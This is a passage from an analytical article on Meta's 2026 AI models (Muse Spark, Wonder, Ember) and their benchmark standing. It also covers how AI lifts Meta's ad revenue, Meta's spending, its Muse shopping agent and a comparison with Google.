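| Date | Model | Months after the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | 9 |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 12 |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 14 |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 15 |
| November 2026 | Muse Ember | 16 |

Meta told Axios that Muse Spark was a major improvement on Llama 4 (*Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026). The model led on some tests of health knowledge and image understanding, but *Life After Llama* reported that it fell short in coding and agentic work. With version 1.1, Meta began charging developers for access to its models. It has kept its best models closed but still releases smaller ones for download, such as Muse Glimmer in August.

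In September, the strongest version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 took third place on the Intelligence Index, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Only Meta's partners could use that version at first. On 12 October, Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger model, Muse Wonder Full, which scored 56. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that this was two points below Claude Opus 5.5 and three above GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Astra on that version of the index, so for about two weeks Meta had a higher-ranked model than Google.

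The ordinary Muse Wonder is much weaker. According to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), it scored 44 in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60. Full's score of 56 is not comparable because it came from an earlier version of the index. Developers can buy Muse Wonder by the token, while Full requires a subscription to Meta's coding agent, Muse Code. Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per test task, slightly more than Gemini 4 Neon, which scores 17 points higher.

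Meta does better with cheap models. Muse Ember scores 36 for 14 cents a task, about a third of what Claude Haiku 5.5 costs for the same score. It has less factual knowledge than similar models, but it often declines to answer instead of guessing. Meta needs a model like this for its free users, as Google needs Flash.

Meta therefore took nine months to produce its first competitive model by a generous standard, and 14 or 15 months by a stricter one. Zuckerberg used the stricter standard when Meta (2026) announced its third-quarter results, calling Muse Wonder "our first frontier model".

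The price is harder to state because the Scale investment bought part of a company as well as Wang's services, and Meta uses its data centres for advertising as well as for Muse. Meta's capital expenditure was $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The 2026 figure was 54% of Meta's revenue, compared with 40% at Alphabet. Meta's free cash flow was −$2.1 billion.

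### Why better models help a social feed

An AI answer can replace a click on a search ad because both help a person finish a task. People scroll through Instagram to see friends, be amused or pass the time, so they have no question for a chatbot to answer. Meta shows them ads between posts. A better model can keep them in the app longer by choosing more interesting posts, which gives Meta room for more ads.

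The replacement effect is therefore weak at Meta, and the size of its existing ad business makes a better model more valuable. At the third-quarter rate, a 1% improvement in ad revenue is worth about $2.5 billion a year to Meta, while a newcomer with no ads would gain nothing from the same improvement.

Chatbots can still compete with Meta for people's time, but there is little sign so far that they have hurt Meta. Li told investors in October that average time spent on Instagram had reached a record and was growing by more than 10% a year, according to a translation of the call in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026). Meta also plans to fill more of the feed with AI-generated pictures and videos. This could damage the feed if people come to see it as artificial, a risk with no close parallel in search.

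Meta's operating profit fell by 37% in the third quarter because of a charge of about $10 billion to settle claims by American states over harm to young users. Without the charge, profit would have risen by 11%. Meta's main conflict may be between its revenue and its users' welfare, and better recommendations could worsen it by keeping people in the app longer.

### How AI raises Meta's ad revenue

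Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* describes two ways for Meta to increase its advertising revenue, showing more ads and charging more for each one, and AI can help with both.

Meta, like Google, sells ads by auction. Its software multiplies an advertiser's bid for a result, such as a sale, by the predicted chance of getting that result from a particular person, then adjusts for the ad's quality. Better predictions make ad views worth more to advertisers. In a hypothetical example, a shoe shop can afford to pay $20 for each sale. If one in 2,000 people who see its ad buys shoes, a thousand views are worth $10 to the shop. If a better model finds people of whom one in 1,600 buys, a thousand views are worth $12.50. Other advertisers benefit from the model too, so competition pushes up the price, and Meta earns more without showing more ads.

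Language models improve the prediction because they can identify what a post or an ad is about. Older systems relied mostly on who had clicked on what, which gave them little information about a new ad. Meta's latest system also uses a language model to predict the best ad for a person without scoring each possible ad.

Advertisers also use AI to produce the ads. A small shop can turn one photograph into many pictures and captions, and Meta's software shows the version that works best more often. More than nine million small businesses used at least one of these tools by July, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Campaigns run through Meta's automated service, Advantage+, brought in more than $75 billion a year, or about a third of ad revenue. Much of that money would have reached Meta anyway, since advertisers were buying ads before the service existed.

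#### Tests of the effect

The best published evidence on ad writing is an experiment by Meta researchers. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write ad text by rewarding it for wording that past results suggested would attract clicks. In a ten-week test with almost 35,000 advertisers, they compared it with Meta's earlier model, which had learned by imitating good examples. The new model raised the share of ad views that led to a click by 6.7%. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the new training method helped. But the experiment did not compare either model with human writers, and it measured clicks rather than sales.

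Meta has reported larger effects from ranking, but in much less detail. Li said in July that recent improvements had raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions, meaning purchases and other results that advertisers want, by 15.7%. That is about 7% more conversions per click (1.157 ÷ 1.083), so the ads were apparently reaching people who were more likely to buy, not just more likely to click. A year earlier, the gains from individual changes were mostly smaller. PPC Land reported that one new ranking model raised conversions on Instagram by more than 2% and another raised conversions in app ads by nearly 3%.

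These figures may overstate what advertisers gain. A system that gets better at finding people who were about to buy anyway will record more conversions without causing more sales. To rule this out, Meta would have to withhold the ads from a random group and compare purchases. Meta reported a 13% rise in additional purchases for an Indian clothing brand that switched to Advantage+, but it chose that example to show investors, probably because the result was good.

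#### Growth in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026 Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. Ad revenue should therefore have grown by:

1.10 × 1.14 = 1.254, or about 25%

The reported figure was 26%, more than twice the growth of Google Search. Li credited better ad performance for much of the price rise, along with a stronger economy.

This growth is weak evidence of how well Wang's division has performed. Meta's revenue was already growing by 26% in the third quarter of 2025, and S&P Global's *Meta postQ snapshot* (2026) put growth at 33% in the first quarter of 2026, before Muse Spark existed. Growth has since slowed to 28% and then 26%. Most of the gains came from specialised ranking models that Meta had developed over several years. Zuckerberg said in October that Meta had begun testing whether Muse Wonder could improve those systems, so the frontier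 model may yet contribute.

### What Google has that Meta lacks

| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud business | $30.7 billion of revenue in the third quarter | No established business |
| Outside customers for AI chips | More than 100 significant TPU customers, by Google's count | None announced |
| Phone system | Android | None |
| Daily audience for its own apps | Billions | 3.6 billion |

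Google can earn back the cost of a model through Search, Cloud, office software and its agreement with Apple, while Meta has had to rely almost entirely on ads. In the third quarter, Meta's apps brought in $1.1 billion in revenue from everything else, mainly paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions.

Meta tried to change this in 2026. In July, Bloomberg reported that it was planning to rent out spare computing power. The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026) reported that Meta's shares rose by more than 10%, while those of CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent computing power to Meta, fell by more than 10%. Later that month, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta had many offers for its computing power at well above what it had paid. But he expected higher profits from selling "intelligence", meaning access to models and agents, and thought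 it would be foolish to sell all its computing power for a quick profit.

On 28 September Meta set up a division to sell that intelligence, the Meta Enterprise Platform, under CJ Desai, former chief executive of the database company MongoDB. It will start with agents, a coding tool and access to Muse models, according to *“Next major pillar”: Zuckerberg launches Meta Enterprise Platform* (Dina, 2026). Millions of businesses already buy Meta's ads, which should help it sell to small firms. A bank choosing a model for its call centre is a different kind of customer, and Google has spent years building a sales force to reach such customers.

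Meta is also a Google Cloud customer. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta had agreed to spend more than $10 billion on the service over six years. Meta earns nothing from Google's AI effort, but Google earns money from Meta's, as it does from Anthropic's.

Meta has already lost revenue because it does not have its own phone operating system. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, and Meta estimated that this would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. Meta hopes that smart glasses will give it a device of its own. But Reality Labs, the division that makes them, had revenue of only $443 million in the third quarter, and Zuckerberg expects it to lose about $15 billion in 2027.

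### An agent that shops

Meta may be creating a conflict of its own. In September 2026 it released a personal agent, also called Muse, which can connect to a person's email and calendar and carry out tasks. More than ten million people in the United States and Canada set it up within about six weeks, and about a quarter of them use it on a given day. Its most popular use is shopping, and the average order is more than $200.

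Someone who asks an AI agent to find and buy running shoes has less use for a shoe ad in the Instagram feed. Meta plans to charge merchants a commission on these sales. At a hypothetical rate of 3%, Meta would earn $6 on a $200 order. Zuckerberg said an American user of Meta's apps brings in hundreds of dollars a year. Replacing $300 of annual ad revenue would take 50 such orders.

Few people would stop opening Instagram because an agent does their shopping, so Meta would probably lose only part of that $300. The loss is more likely to come from advertisers than from users. If agents choose by price and reviews, a shoe shop may decide that advertising in the feed is worth less. Muse is also expensive to run, and Meta has held back its worldwide release while it tries to make the agent ten times as efficient. Meta's ad revenue is growing by 26%, so there is no sign of this loss yet.

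### Comparing the two companies

Zuckerberg put an outsider in charge of Meta's AI work who had to recruit a team, and the team's first model took nine months. Pichai promoted a man who was already running much of Gemini, and the next model was already in training. Meta's experience is a reason to give Google's new management more time before judging it. Waiting that long from August 2026 would mean May 2027, but Google should need less time because it did not have to rebuild its laboratory.

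Meta's recovery is also weak evidence that changing the leader works. Over the same period, Meta sharply increased spending on data centres, hired researchers from its rivals and stopped giving away its best models. Any of these could also have helped with LeCun's former colleagues in charge. Some recovery was likely anyway, as it was at Google.

The comparison is more useful on coding. One DeepMind engineer blamed Google's weakness there on its preoccupation with search traffic and chat, but Meta had no search traffic to protect and Muse Spark was weak at coding too. A simpler explanation for both companies is that they serve billions of people who pay nothing and mostly don't write software, so their managers paid more attention to chat. If so, advertising can distract a laboratory even where AI does no harm to the ads, because advertising determines whom the company thinks of as its users.

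Google's search ad business grew by 12%, while Meta's ad business, which is nearly the same size, grew by 26%. One would expect this gap if AI answers replaced some of the search results that Google sells ads beside, and helped social feeds. But Meta was also adding ads to Threads and WhatsApp, which had few or none, and Search was growing more slowly than Meta before AI Mode existed. With only two companies, it is impossible to separate the effect of AI from these differences.
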